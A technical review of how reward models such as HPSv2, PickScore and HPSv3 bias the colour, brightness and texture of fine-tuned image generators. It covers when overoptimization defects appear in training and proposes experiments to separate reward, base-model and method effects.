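| Inpainting model | Reward | Brightness | Composition | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
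| BrushNet | HPSv2 | 79.2 | 83.0 | 81.3 |
| BrushNet | Ensemble | 78.2 | 80.9 | 78.5 |
| BrushNet | PickScore | 73.5 | 75.0 | 70.6 |
| FLUX.1 Fill | HPSv2 | 76.6 | 74.5 | 71.0 |
| FLUX.1 Fill | Ensemble | 76.4 | 74.1 | 70.5 |
| FLUX.1 Fill | PickScore | 76.1 | 73.5 | 69.8 |

HPSv2 is highest and PickScore lowest in every column, for both models. A second vision-language model, Qwen3-VL, produced the same order in all six comparisons, though with smaller gaps. The ensemble, which includes both rewards, always falls between them, as expected if the reward causes the difference.

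The gap between HPSv2 and PickScore varies far more in size than in direction. On colour, it is 10.6 points for BrushNet but only 1.2 for FLUX.1 Fill. Training strength may explain part of this difference. After a search for the best settings, the study used a learning rate for HPSv2 that was 100 times PickScore's on BrushNet and 10 times PickScore's on FLUX.1 Fill. If the graded pictures came from those settings, the gap is larger where HPSv2's learning rate was higher relative to PickScore's. HPSv2 also had a stronger penalty for departing from the base model, which would offset some of the effect of its higher learning rate.

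The table also omits the untrained models. It shows that pictures from models trained on PickScore are dimmer and more muted than those from models trained on HPSv2, but they could still be brighter than the base model's.

### The explanation from training data

*Follow-Your-Preference++* traces the two biases to the choices people made when the reward models' training data was collected. GPT-4 graded the winning and losing pictures in 1,000 pairs each from HPDv2, the dataset used to train HPSv2, and Pick-a-Pic, the dataset used to train PickScore.

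| Dataset | Brightness, winner minus loser | Composition | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPDv2 | +1.41 | +3.65 | +4.07 |
| Pick-a-Pic | +0.01 | +0.25 | −0.19 |

The HPDv2 figures fit the account well. Winners were brighter, busier and more colourful, so a model trained to predict winners could learn to reward those qualities. The Pick-a-Pic figures don't explain a preference for dim or muted pictures. Gaps this close to zero suggest a reward model that neither favours nor penalises colour, and images optimised for it would look muted only beside those optimised for HPSv2.

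Even the HPDv2 gaps may not mean that annotators preferred vivid colour. *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (2026), a study of lost variety in reward-trained generators, describes each HPDv2 comparison as a pair of pictures from different generators. If stronger generators also tend to produce more vivid pictures, their pictures could win because they are better drawn. A reward model would then learn to associate vivid colour with winning, whether or not the annotators cared about colour.

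The datasets also differ in subject matter. *Beyond the Dirac Delta* notes that many HPDv2 prompts were cleaned to remove style keywords and reduce sexual content, while Pick-a-Pic users wrote whatever prompts they liked.

The two rewards usually score the same picture higher, so "opposite" is also too strong a word for their preferences. In a comparison by Ma and colleagues, HPSv2 correctly predicted 83.3% of the choices in HPDv2's test set and PickScore 79.8%. Since these shares add up to 163.1%, both must have been right on at least 63.1% of the pairs. Their differences over colour appear when other qualities are similar, as in reward fine-tuning, where the candidates come from one generator and one prompt.

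### Muted, purple or harsh?

Shen and colleagues make the most specific claims about colour. In the introduction to their paper on SRPO, they write that HPSv2 develops a preference for reddish tones, PickScore for purple images and ImageReward for overexposed areas, but give no measurements for any of the three.

The claim about ImageReward has independent support, since Beltran-Velez and colleagues measured a drift towards brighter and whiter pictures when they trained on it. Nobody seems to have measured the red or purple tint. The chroma variance that Pan and colleagues computed would miss a uniform tint.

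Descriptions of PickScore's defects conflict the most. *Follow-Your-Preference++* reports dim, muted pictures, while Shen and colleagues report purple ones. Pan and colleagues found higher contrast after training on it, and Ma and colleagues saw excessive colour saturation when they used it to select pictures.

Some of these descriptions are compatible, because brightness, contrast, tint and saturation are separate properties. Suppose half the pixels in a picture have a luminance of 0.4 and half 0.6, so the average is 0.5 and the variance is 0.01. If training moves the two groups to 0.1 and 0.7, the average drops to 0.4 and the variance rises to 0.09, so the picture is dimmer and has much more contrast. It could also have a faint purple tint and still look muted.

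Excessive saturation and muted colour are harder to reconcile. Ma and colleagues used PickScore to select pictures, without fine-tuning any generator. PickScore chose the best of four generators, then the best picture from that generator. The generator added noise to that picture and drew new versions from it, and the process repeated for several rounds. PickScore could therefore have picked a generator that already produced strong colours. When HPSv3 made the choices instead, the same procedure did not produce this oversaturation, so the selection itself mattered. But the evidence is a set of sample pictures in the paper that introduced HPSv3, PickScore's competitor.

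### The same reward on a vivid and a plain generator

The base model may explain much of the remaining conflict. The inpainting study is a good test because it first compared the nine rewards at a single learning rate. HPSv2 can serve as a rough gauge of vividness here, and the figures show its average score before and after training.

| Training reward | BrushNet, HPSv2 score | FLUX.1 Fill, HPSv2 score |
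|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 27.509 | 27.476 |
| Random pairs | 27.501 | 27.475 |
| PickScore | 27.322 | 27.530 |
| HPSv2 | 27.818 | 27.605 |

Whether PickScore and HPSv2 conflicted depended on the base model. Training on PickScore lowered BrushNet's HPSv2 score but raised FLUX.1 Fill's. Both changes were far larger than the change with random pairs, and they had the same signs on a second test set, EditBench. On FLUX.1 Fill, training on HPSv2 produced a slightly higher PickScore than training on PickScore itself (22.356 against 22.341).

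A simple model of taste would produce this pattern. Suppose each reward prefers a certain level of vividness $v^*$ and penalises distance from it:

$$r(v) = -(v - v^*)^2, \qquad \frac{dr}{dv} = 2\,(v^* - v)$$

Suppose that, on a colour vividness scale from 0 to 10, PickScore is highest at 6 and HPSv2 at 9. If a generator starts at 7, optimizing for PickScore mutes its colours, while optimizing for HPSv2 strengthens them. If it starts at 4, both rewards strengthen its colours, HPSv2 more so. PickScore would then appear to mute colours in one study and strengthen them in another.

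The colour grades after PickScore training fit this idea. They were 70.6 for BrushNet and 69.8 for FLUX.1 Fill, as if both had approached the same level. The grades after HPSv2 training, 81.3 and 71.0, do not fit it unless the gentler training of FLUX.1 Fill stopped it well short of HPSv2's preferred level. The idea of a preferred level is a guess, and the experiments were not designed to test it. It also could not explain oversaturation beyond what the reward favours, such as any produced by longer velocities.

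The effect of HPSv3 on prompt fidelity also varied between experiments. Training on it lowered the checklist score of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium by 14% in the experiment by Ban and colleagues. In the experiment by Ma, Li and colleagues, it improved FLUX.1-dev on two prompt-matching benchmarks, despite the noise in the pictures. The experiments also used different training methods and tests, so the base model is only one possible reason for the difference.

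### The same reward with different training methods

Shen and colleagues' SRPO experiments compare training methods more cleanly because they use one base model, FLUX.1-dev, and one reward, HPSv2.1. The last column measures how much more a picture resembles a photograph than a computer rendering, according to HPSv2.1 itself.

| Training method | HPSv2.1 | GenEval | Photograph over rendering |
|---|---|---|---|
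| None | 0.289 | 0.678 | 0.463 |
| ReFL | 0.298 | 0.656 | 0.470 |
| DRaFT | 0.296 | 0.636 | 0.458 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.297 | 0.585 | 0.414 |

The three methods all raised the trained score by 0.007 to 0.009, but GenEval fell by 0.022 under ReFL and by 0.093 under DanceGRPO. ReFL moved the pictures slightly towards photographs, while DanceGRPO moved them clearly towards renderings. The style drift seen with HPSv2.1 therefore depends heavily on how the generator was trained and isn't a property of the reward model alone.

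The comparison doesn't isolate the reason, because DanceGRPO used 480 GPU-hours and ReFL used 16, and their sampling settings also differed. The result still shows that even an equal gain in score is a poor way to match two training runs.

Shen and colleagues also used PickScore to train the model on only the first quarter of the noise levels, only the last quarter, or all of them. For each of 200 prompts, annotators compared the three pictures and marked the worst for faults such as too much saturation, too much smoothness or missing detail. They most often marked pictures from the model trained on only the last quarter. The researchers attribute this to overfitting to PickScore's bias toward smooth images, but all three runs used the same reward, so the choice of noise levels determined how strongly that bias showed.

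Some biases appear without any change to the generator's weights, which makes the reward a more likely cause. *Learning Sampling Parameters for Diffusion Models* (2026) tuned only the generation settings of Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX. For most of these settings, tuning raised the rate at which HPSv3 preferred the new pictures but lowered the rate for Gemini, a vision-language model. In one example, the prompt asked for a hallway in the style of black-and-white film, and HPSv3 scored the colour picture higher than the black-and-white one.

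### Different versions under one name

Reward models in the same family, such as HPS, can differ considerably. HPSv2 and HPSv2.1 are built on CLIP, while HPSv3 is built on a large vision-language model. Ma and colleagues found that HPSv2 predicted 65.3% of the human choices in HPSv3's test set, compared with 76.9% for HPSv3. The two models therefore disagree often enough that a defect observed with one may not appear with the other.

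HPSv3's network accepts larger pictures, but Ma and colleagues resized its training pictures to about 448 by 448 pixels, so it may be nearly as insensitive to the finest texture as the older CLIP-based rewards.

"Aesthetic score" can also refer to different models. Shen and colleagues used version 2.5 of an aesthetic predictor, while Clark and colleagues trained on the LAION predictor.

*HPSv3++* (2026) shows sample pictures from three base models, Qwen-Image, FLUX.1-dev and SDXL, at successive stages of training on HPSv3 and on its successor, HPSv3++. The successor learned from separate judgements of aesthetics and of how well pictures follow their prompts, and from pictures by generators of different strength. Comparing the samples can help trace a defect to the reward model or the base model, but it can't show how often the defect occurs.

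### What happens when rewards are mixed

Developers often add a second reward whose bias should cancel the first one's. Shen and colleagues mention pairing CLIPScore, which underexposes pictures, with HPSv2.1, which oversaturates them. They argue that this only trades one defect against the other. In their tests, the combination produced a compromise between the two looks and did not restore natural texture.

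Combining rewards works better when they measure different things. Ban and colleagues trained FLUX.1-dev for 1,250 steps on PickScore, on a checklist of questions about the prompt, and on both together. Training on PickScore alone lowered the checklist score by 1.1%, and training on the checklist alone lowered PickScore by 2.5%. Training on both raised PickScore by 3.5% and the checklist score by 10.5%, compared with a 6.8% gain in the checklist score from training on the checklist alone.

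The method of combining them matters. A plain weighted sum lets the reward with the larger spread dominate the training signal. Ban and colleagues instead standardised each reward within its group of pictures before adding them:

$$A(i,j) = \sum_k w_k\,\frac{r_k(i,j) - \mu_{k,i}}{\sigma_{k,i} + \varepsilon}$$

Here $r_k(i,j)$ is reward $k$ for picture $j$ of prompt $i$, $\mu_{k,i}$ and $\sigma_{k,i}$ are the group's mean and standard deviation for that reward, $w_k$ is its weight, and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant. If PickScore varied by 0.01 within a group and the checklist by 0.2, the checklist would count about 20 times as much in a plain sum with equal weights, but the two would count equally after standardising.

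Combining reward models can't remove a bias they share. In *Follow-Your-Preference++*, an ensemble of nine rewards still showed signs of reward hacking. Models trained on it scored well on other reward models, but GPT-4 rated them lower than models trained with a calibrated version of the ensemble. Even the calibrated version amplified the rewards' shared biases, so the researchers gave extra weight to CLIPScore and Perception Encoder to offset them.

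### An experiment that would separate the causes

To separate these influences, researchers would have to train every combination of reward, base model and training method and measure the same properties each time. Let $\Delta_{rbm}$ be the change in one property, such as average brightness, when base model $b$ is trained on reward $r$ with method $m$. It splits into parts:

$$\Delta_{rbm} = \mu + R_r + B_b + M_m + (RB)_{rb} + (RM)_{rm} + (BM)_{bm} + \epsilon_{rbm}$$

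The term $\mu$ is the average change over all runs, and $R_r$, $B_b$ and $M_m$ are the separate effects of the reward, the base model and the method. The paired terms are effects that appear only when two of these are combined, and $\epsilon_{rbm}$ is everything else, including chance. A claim such as "PickScore makes pictures purple" is about $R_r$. If PickScore lowered colourfulness by 6 points on a vivid generator and raised it by 4 on a plain one, its average effect would be only −1, and the large effects would be in $(RB)_{rb}$.

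Testing every combination of six rewards with usable gradients (the aesthetic predictor, CLIPScore, ImageReward, PickScore, HPSv2.1 and HPSv3), two base models, two methods and three random seeds would take 72 training runs. Based on the GPU time that Shen and colleagues report for ReFL and DanceGRPO on FLUX.1-dev, those runs would need about 18,000 GPU-hours. A smaller version with only PickScore and HPSv2.1 would need about 6,000 and would still test the most disputed claims.

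The runs would have to stop at comparable points. Matching them by number of steps works poorly because methods learn at different speeds, and matching them by score works poorly because rewards have different scales. It would be better to compare runs when their pictures have moved equally far from the base model's, measured for example by LPIPS distance between pictures made from the same starting noise.

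The measurements should include tint, using the chroma channels $C_b$ and $C_r$ that Pan and colleagues computed. A red tint raises the average $C_r$ and lowers the average $C_b$, while a purple tint raises both. The share of pixels with a luminance above 0.95 would test the claim about overexposure. People would need to judge structure, because automatic judges are least reliable on it. Comparison with real photographs would show whether a change makes the pictures more or less realistic.

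Researchers could first run a test that takes much less compute because it needs no training. They would take a few thousand pictures, both dull and vivid, make copies that are slightly redder, more purple, brighter or more colourful, and score the originals and copies with each reward model. Each copy would differ from its original in only one property, so that property must have caused any change in score. If PickScore's score rose with added colour on the dull pictures and fell on the vivid ones, that would strongly support the idea that its score peaks at a certain level of colour. If no reward model gave higher scores to the harsh contrast that appears after training, researchers could focus on the training methods when looking for its cause.

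## How soon in training does each defect appear?

Published experiments don't show when most defects first appear. Papers usually show a defect in pictures from the end of training or from a few points along the way, and only a handful track a measure of quality throughout the run. Generators seem to start producing near-identical pictures late in training, after a period in which the pictures improve. It is unknown whether colours go wrong before or after noise appears.

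### Why steps and epochs are not comparable

Researchers report training length in steps, iterations or epochs, and the same unit can mean very different amounts of training. For Hong and colleagues, an epoch was one pass through the training prompts, or about 1,000 steps. In the DDPO run on 45 animal names, an epoch was a round of 512 scored pictures. The length of 3 epochs in the first case and 250 in the second therefore can't be compared by epoch count alone.

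The size of a step varies just as much. In the policy-gradient method of Zhang and colleagues, one iteration generates 2,048 pictures (16 on each of 128 GPUs) and then updates the weights five times. That is 512 times as many pictures as the 4 per step that Clark and colleagues list for their small experiments.

Even two steps of the same run can differ. In their longer runs, Clark and colleagues multiplied the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, by

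$$\min\left(\frac{10}{\sqrt{s}},\; 1\right)$$

where $s$ is the step number. The factor is 1 for the first 100 steps and falls to 0.1 by step 10,000. Adding it up over the run, the first 2,750 steps or so account for half of the total. A defect that appears at step 2,750 of 10,000 has therefore arrived about halfway through the training, if learning rate is the measure.

A more useful unit is the number of generated pictures that the reward model has scored:

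$$N = \text{iterations} \times \text{pictures per GPU} \times \text{GPUs}$$

Which of two methods trains faster can depend on the unit of measurement, as the experiments of Zhang and colleagues show. They report that their method converged in about 1,000 steps, while DRaFT needed about 4,000, and they present this as evidence against the belief that reinforcement learning is slow. Their method scored $1{,}000 \times 16 \times 128 \approx 2.0$ million pictures. Their version of DRaFT used 3 pictures per GPU, so it needed only $4{,}000 \times 3 \times 128 \approx 1.5$ million. DRaFT also took less time to train, at 8.4 hours compared with 12.1 for their method.

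The unit is ambiguous because the version of DRaFT in that comparison also scores extra copies of each finished picture, made by adding a little noise and having the generator remove it. With the two extra copies that Clark and colleagues recommend, the reward model gives three scores per generated picture, or about 4.6 million in total. The counts below include only generated pictures. They allow comparisons of how long methods were trained, but not how strongly, which also depends on whether a method uses the reward's gradient.

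For some runs, iterations can't be converted into numbers of images. Pan and colleagues used 2 images per GPU on 8 GPUs for one of their generators, but they don't state how many such batches make up an iteration.

### The dated evidence

*GRPO-Guard* (2026), which proposes a way to limit the size of updates in GRPO training, reports one of the few experiments that track quality during training. Its supplement describes training Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and FLUX.1-dev with Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO. The rewards included GenEval, which tests for requested objects, and a test of whether the generator can write legible text.

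The table sets these runs beside the others with some information about timing.

| Study | Base model | Reward | Method | Training length | First reported defect | How the onset was dated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clark and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | LAION aesthetic | DRaFT, ReFL | 2,000 steps, about 8,000 pictures | Near-identical animals | Seen in samples |
| Deng and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | LAION aesthetic | DDPO | 250 epochs, 128,000 pictures | Prompt ignored, pictures alike | Seen in samples from the end |
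| Zhang and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 2 | ImageReward | ReFL | 6.9 hours on 128 GPUs | High-frequency noise | Seen in samples at successive iterations |
| Zhang and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 2 | ImageReward | Policy gradient | 1,000 iterations, 2.0 million pictures | Less varied skin tones | Measured at the end only |
| Hong and colleagues | Janus-Pro 1B (autoregressive) | HPS | Reinforcement learning | About 3,000 steps | Worse prompt matching, then a breakdown after step 1,200 | Measured, as curves |
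| *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | Its own reward model | Faster Flow-GRPO | At least 780 steps | Anime and illustration by default | Seen in samples, beside a PickScore curve |
| Ma, Li and colleagues | FLUX.1-dev | HPSv3 | Reward gradient | A few hundred steps | Oversaturation and high-frequency noise | Seen in samples |
| Pan and colleagues | FLUX.2 4B | PickScore | DiffusionNFT | 200 iterations | Falling realism | Measured at iterations 160, 180 and 200 |
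| *GRPO-Guard* | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, FLUX.1-dev | GenEval, text rendering | Flow-GRPO, DanceGRPO | Not stated in the supplement | Plain layouts and leftover noise | Overall quality tracked, defects seen in samples |

Zhang and colleagues measured how far skin tones were from an even spread across four categories. This distance rose from 0.567 for the base model to 0.659 after training on ImageReward. It is harder to tell when ReFL's noise first appears, because the only evidence is samples from several iterations.

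Only Pan and colleagues report numbers for one generator at several late checkpoints. The last column is a vision-language model's rating out of 10.

| Model | PickScore | Forensic realism | AI quality rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.802 | – | – |
| Iteration 160 | 0.898 | 0.259 | 6.08 |
| Iteration 180 | 0.901 | 0.252 | 5.99 |
| Iteration 200 | 0.905 | 0.240 | 6.05 |
| Iteration 200, with the length penalty | 0.910 | 0.274 | 6.16 |

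Over the last 40 iterations, PickScore kept rising while realism fell, which is overoptimization if the detector is a fair judge of quality. The AI rating went down and then up, so it doesn't confirm the decline. By iteration 160 the generator had made 93% of its eventual gain in PickScore. The table has no realism score for the base model or any earlier checkpoint, so the decline could have started at any point up to iteration 180.

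The same gap weakens Pan and colleagues' claim that early stopping can't explain the benefit of their length penalty. They base the claim on the penalised model being more realistic than the plain model at all three checkpoints, but this only rules out stopping in the last fifth of the run. A plain model from iteration 80 might be more realistic than both models at those checkpoints, though with a lower PickScore.

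Hong and colleagues come closest to timing several defects at once, because they plotted scores for appearance, prompt matching and malformed objects throughout training. In the HPS run, the metrics broke down shortly after step 1,200, where the published curves stop. If the HPS score fell along with the others, this was a training failure rather than overoptimization. They report when the metrics broke down but not when prompt matching first declined, and they judged oversaturation from sample images.

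*GRPO-Guard* monitored training in a way that any developer could easily copy, tracking PickScore as the gold score while the generator trained on GenEval or text rendering. Neither of those rewards measures how attractive a picture is, so PickScore had a reasonable chance of detecting defects they missed. But PickScore is also a learned proxy with its own biases, and a drop in it doesn't identify the defect. The final evaluation also used HPSv2, ImageReward and UnifiedReward, which may share some of those biases. Human evaluators compared 100 pairs on each of the two tasks and clearly preferred the *GRPO-Guard* pictures for image quality and overall, which supports the view that the ordinary runs had over-optimized their rewards.

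### What the evidence supports about order

None of the studies in the table reports when each of two defects appeared in the same run, so there is no direct evidence that colour defects appear first, followed by noise, distortion and then repetition.

The best-supported finding is that serious failures such as repetition appear after a period of improvement. Clark and colleagues' animal pictures got better before they became nearly identical, and the score-only version of *FAIL* improved textures before it collapsed at about step 450. The anime style in *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* also appeared after an early phase in which PickScore rose. These cases involve different models and rewards, so we can't tell from them which failure tends to appear first.

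The closest evidence for colour and noise is the HPSv3 run of Ma, Li and colleagues, which produced both defects, but the paper doesn't report which came first. Other defects may not have started during training. Many malformed objects, for example, were probably there at step 0 and stayed.

Two defects in the same generator can also come from different parts of the denoising process. The supplement to *GRPO-Guard* compares the final images that a base model and an overtrained one predict at each generation step. In the noisiest steps, the overtrained model already predicted a bare layout with little more than a dog and a table. In the last steps, it failed to refine the detail and left noise behind. The two faults could therefore have developed at different speeds during training, but the comparison includes only one overtrained model, so it can't show whether they did.

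Some defects may also seem to appear earlier because they are easier to see in sample pictures. A colour cast covers the whole picture and is obvious at thumbnail size, while a malformed finger takes up about a thousandth of it. A researcher who scans a grid of samples would probably report the colour cast first even if both defects had started at the same time.

### What changes the speed

Learning rate is the most obvious influence on when defects appear, but studies rarely vary it alone. *GRPO-Guard* trained the ordinary methods at 0.0003 and its own method at 0.0001 on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, and at 0.0002 on FLUX.1-dev. The smaller updates may explain some of the delay in its method's defects.

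Access to the reward gradient speeds up training the most. Clark and colleagues' gradient-based runs had produced near-identical animals by the time they had generated about 8,000 pictures. DDPO, which does not use this gradient, needed 50,000 scored pictures to raise the aesthetic score to 7.4, according to figures Clark and colleagues obtained from its developers.

The choice of denoising steps to train also matters. Clark and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 on HPSv2 for 10,000 steps, varying how many denoising steps they backpropagated through.

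| Generation steps the gradient passes through | HPSv2 after training |
|---|---|
| Base model, no training | 0.270 |
| All 50 | 0.303 |
| Last 10 | 0.343 |
| Last 5 | 0.350 |
| Last 1 | 0.347 |

The gradient exploded over a long chain, which slowed learning. Training only the last step also affected the whole generation process. The trained weights barely changed the pictures when applied in just the last few steps, and had a substantial effect only when applied in 10 to 20 steps. A defect that enters through the last step can therefore spread to the layout.

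GRPO methods have a safeguard that should slow the drift. It compares the probability of a generation step under the new weights with its probability under the old ones:

$$\rho = \frac{p_{\text{new}}}{p_{\text{old}}}$$

Once $\rho$ passes $1+\varepsilon$ for a high-scoring picture, training stops making that step more likely. *GRPO-Guard* found that this upper limit never applied in Flow-GRPO, while the lower limit, $1-\varepsilon$, applied often but only at the final generation step. The supplement attributes the overoptimization to the lack of any limit on updates that make high-scoring pictures more likely.

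Keeping a model close to its base model delays defects but usually lowers reward. In the text-rendering run, a KL penalty with a weight of 0.04 slowed Flow-GRPO substantially. Clark and colleagues trained on HPSv2 and used PickScore to compare early stopping, a KL penalty, and scaling down the trained add-on weights after training. Scaling worked best, and they reduced the weights to 0.75 of their trained size for their most polished model.

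Pan and colleagues report a realism of 0.256 with a penalty of weight 0.001 on distance from the base model, and 0.259 without the penalty. But the 0.259 is the unpenalised model's value at iteration 160, and the PickScore reported with it matches that iteration too. By iteration 200, that model's realism had dropped to 0.240. Comparing models at equal PickScore is fairer. The penalised model had a PickScore of 0.903, and interpolating between the unpenalised checkpoints gives a realism of about 0.245 at that score, so the penalty added about 0.01. A penalty ten times weaker added about 0.017 by the same method. It is hard to see why a weaker penalty should help more, so differences between runs may be as large as the effect.

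### Why the reward curve hides the onset

A rising reward curve gives no warning because genuine improvement and exploitation both raise it. Let $n$ be the training length in units of 10,000 scored pictures. Suppose training improves the drawing by $a = n/2$ and adds vividness $v = n$, and that the reward model counts both in full:

$$r = a + v = 1.5\,n$$

People like some vividness but tire of it, so their judgement of quality is

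$$u = a + v - \frac{v^2}{2} = 1.5\,n - \frac{n^2}{2}$$

The reward curve is a straight line. Extra vividness starts to lower quality once $v$ passes 1, after 10,000 pictures, but total quality keeps rising until $n = 1.5$, or 15,000 pictures, because the drawing is still improving.

A gold score would follow $u$ and put the start of the problem at 15,000 pictures, 50% later than the point where the colours began to do harm. Tracking a gold score is much better than watching the reward, but it only shows when the harm outweighs the gains. Finding when the defect itself appears requires a measure of vividness.

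### How to date each defect

To find when each defect appears, researchers could fix 500 prompts and four starting noises for each, keep the guidance scale and number of generation steps constant, and generate the 2,000 pictures with every saved version of the model, starting with the base model. Each picture from a later version would then be paired with the base model's picture for the same prompt and noise.

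Nobody knows the onset even to within a factor of ten, so the checkpoints should start close together and spread out. Saving the model after 500 scored pictures, then 1,000, 2,000 and so on up to about 2 million gives 13 checkpoints, or 14 with the base model. Testing them all would add 28,000 pictures, about 1.4% of the number used in training. The researchers could then test extra checkpoints around the point where a measure starts to change, if they had saved enough versions of the model.

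Each defect needs its own detector, and most of the tools already exist.

| Defect | What to measure |
|---|---|
| Strong colour and contrast | Luminance variance, average tint, share of pixels at pure black or white |
| Noise | Fine-detail variance in areas that are smooth in the base model's picture |
| Lost texture | Fine-detail variance in areas that are textured in the base model's picture |
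| Malformed objects | A structural-error detector such as ARGUS, with people checking a sample |
| Drift from photographs | Forensic realism, on prompts that ask for photographs |
| Neglect of the prompt | A checklist of yes-or-no questions |
| Repetition | LPIPS distance between pictures from different starting noises, and between pictures from different prompts |

Grain raises fine-detail variance and waxy skin lowers it, so the two can cancel out on average. Fixing the starting noise solves this as long as the layout stays close to the base model's, because the same patch of sky can be checked for noise and the same sweater for smoothing. The method fails once the composition changes, which would itself be worth recording.

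The onset of a defect can be defined as the first checkpoint at which its measure passes a threshold and stays past it for the rest of the run. Statistical significance is a poor threshold because some detectors are far more sensitive than others. With it, colour defects would seem to appear first simply because colour is easier to measure. With 2,000 matched pairs, a contrast shift of 0.07 standard deviations of the paired differences is three standard errors, yet no viewer would notice it. For malformed objects, three standard errors is about 4.6 percentage points, assuming a success rate of 62%, as in base FLUX.1-dev, and treating the pictures as independent.

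A small human study could set fairer thresholds by finding, for each measure, the smallest change that three-quarters of viewers notice when comparing two pictures side by side. Each defect's onset would be reported as an interval between two checkpoints, for example between 8,000 and 16,000 pictures. The researchers would repeat the training with at least three random seeds and could claim that one defect comes before another only if its interval ended before the other's began in every run.
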